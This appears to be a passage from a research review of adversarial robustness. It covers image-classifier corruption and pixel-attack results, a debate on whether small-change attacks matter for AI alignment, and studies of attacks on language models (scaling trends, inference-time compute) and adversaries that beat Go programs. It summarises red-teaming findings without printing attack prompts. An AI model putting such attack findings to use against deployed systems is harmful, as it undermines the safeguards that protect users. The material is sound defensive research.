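On CIFAR-10-C, AdA alone lowered the average error from 29.37% to 15.47%. Random weight changes without a search left it at 28.35%, so the search produced nearly all of the gain. AdA worked best with AugMix and DeepAugment, two existing methods that distort images at random. The three together reached a record 7.83%, but the two older methods had already reached 7.99% without AdA.

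The improvement was larger on ImageNet, where the score compares a network's errors with those of an older network, AlexNet, and lower is better. The score fell from 82.4 with ordinary training to 70.1 with the two older methods, and to 62.9 when Calian and colleagues added AdA with four image-producing networks.

### Little help against norm-bounded attacks

Training against realistic changes gave much less robustness to pixel attacks than adversarial training did. A CIFAR-10 network trained with AdA alone had 41.1% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, compared with 0.5% for ordinary training and 78.2% for adversarial training. The combination that set the corruption record reached 50.0% at this limit but only 13.9% at 4/255, half the usual limit. On ImageNet, no version exceeded 1.2% at 2/255.

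Gowal and colleagues did not test AdvMix against norm-bounded attacks. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* lists it among methods that improve robustness to realistic changes but not to norm-bounded ones. The AdA results suggest that this claim is slightly too strong, since searching over distortions gives some protection against very small pixel changes.

In DeepMind's 2021 work, by contrast, the generative models only supplied more images, and the attacker still changed pixels.

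### Does the small-change problem matter for safety?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the usual threat model has little to do with real security. It assumes someone else chooses the image and the attacker may change it only imperceptibly. They looked for practical situations with both restrictions and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. An attacker who chooses the image can use one the network already gets wrong, and even the best robust transformer misclassifies about 4% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

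In an example from Kang and colleagues that is closer to the research problem, online advertisers alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers. But these advertisers adapt to each new blocker and have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit, so the example also supports testing against unforeseen attacks.

Uesato and colleagues argued in 2018 that small changes are still worth studying because they are a simpler version of the general problem of worst-case behaviour. Salvatore and colleagues, whose 2026 paper compares network and human perception, call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" and a "cautionary tale" for AI alignment. They argue that if networks cannot classify reliably throughout a small region around a photograph, getting good behaviour over all possible text and images may be harder still.

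The two positions are compatible, because an unrealistic problem can still reveal a real weakness. The warning depends on the image problem being the easier one. In some ways it is harder for the defender, because the attacker knows every weight and can adjust 3,072 values almost continuously, while many attackers of deployed systems can only submit text. Failure on CIFAR-10 therefore does not prove that other systems will fail, so it is better to test them directly.

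### How far other systems are comparable

The attacks on these systems differ too much to put their results on one scale.

| | Image classifiers | Language models | Go programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | Text, with no standard limit on changes | Any legal moves |
| Usual measure | Share of images still classified correctly | Share of attacks that succeed | Share of games the attacker wins |
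| Estimate of the best possible result | About 90%, from a small human study | None agreed | None agreed |

Researchers can compare the direction of trends in language models and image classifiers, such as whether larger models or more adversarial training help. But they can't say that a language model that resists 90% of attacks is more robust than an image classifier with 75% robust accuracy.

### Scale and adversarial training in language models

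In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied models of many sizes from several families, mainly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to benefit from it, but they needed more computation because each example takes more computation to process. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise found that a larger image classifier is not always the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

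Running PGD for far longer barely lowered the robust accuracy of the public TRADES network, an image classifier. In Howe and colleagues' experiments on language models, however, the attacks' success rate kept rising smoothly as they used more computation, even against adversarially trained models. A published success rate for a language model therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of computation the attack used.

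Howe and colleagues also found that attackers benefited faster than defenders from more computation at every model size they studied. The trend across sizes suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger, adversarially trained models, but this is an extrapolation, as are the image scaling law's predictions far beyond the largest training runs.

Extra computation can also help after training. In January 2025, OpenAI published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They tested two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks in the study. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computation before answering. There were important exceptions, including requests for which it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules, because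 more reasoning can't reliably resolve that ambiguity.

The standard image classifiers have no equivalent, because they do the same fixed calculation for every image.

### Go programs that trained against their attackers

Earlier research had found that simple adversarial strategies could beat the best Go programs, although Go should be a favourable case for adversarial training. Its rules are exact, and the best programs are far stronger than any human and learn by playing against an opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo, a leading open-source program: training on hand-built positions based on known attacks, repeated rounds of training against newly trained adversaries, and replacing the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer.

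Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the reliably successful new strategies exploited variations of the same broad weakness as the earlier attacks, so the programs had learned to handle particular attacks but not the whole family.

Adversarially trained image classifiers generalise better to new attacks within their threat model than adversarially trained Go programs do. Moving from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the public TRADES network's accuracy by only 3.5 points. One probable reason is that attacks on image classifiers take less computation to find. Ten gradient steps find a nearly worst-case pixel change, so training can use a new attack on every image at every step. A Go adversary is a program that needs long training, so a defender can train against only a few of them.
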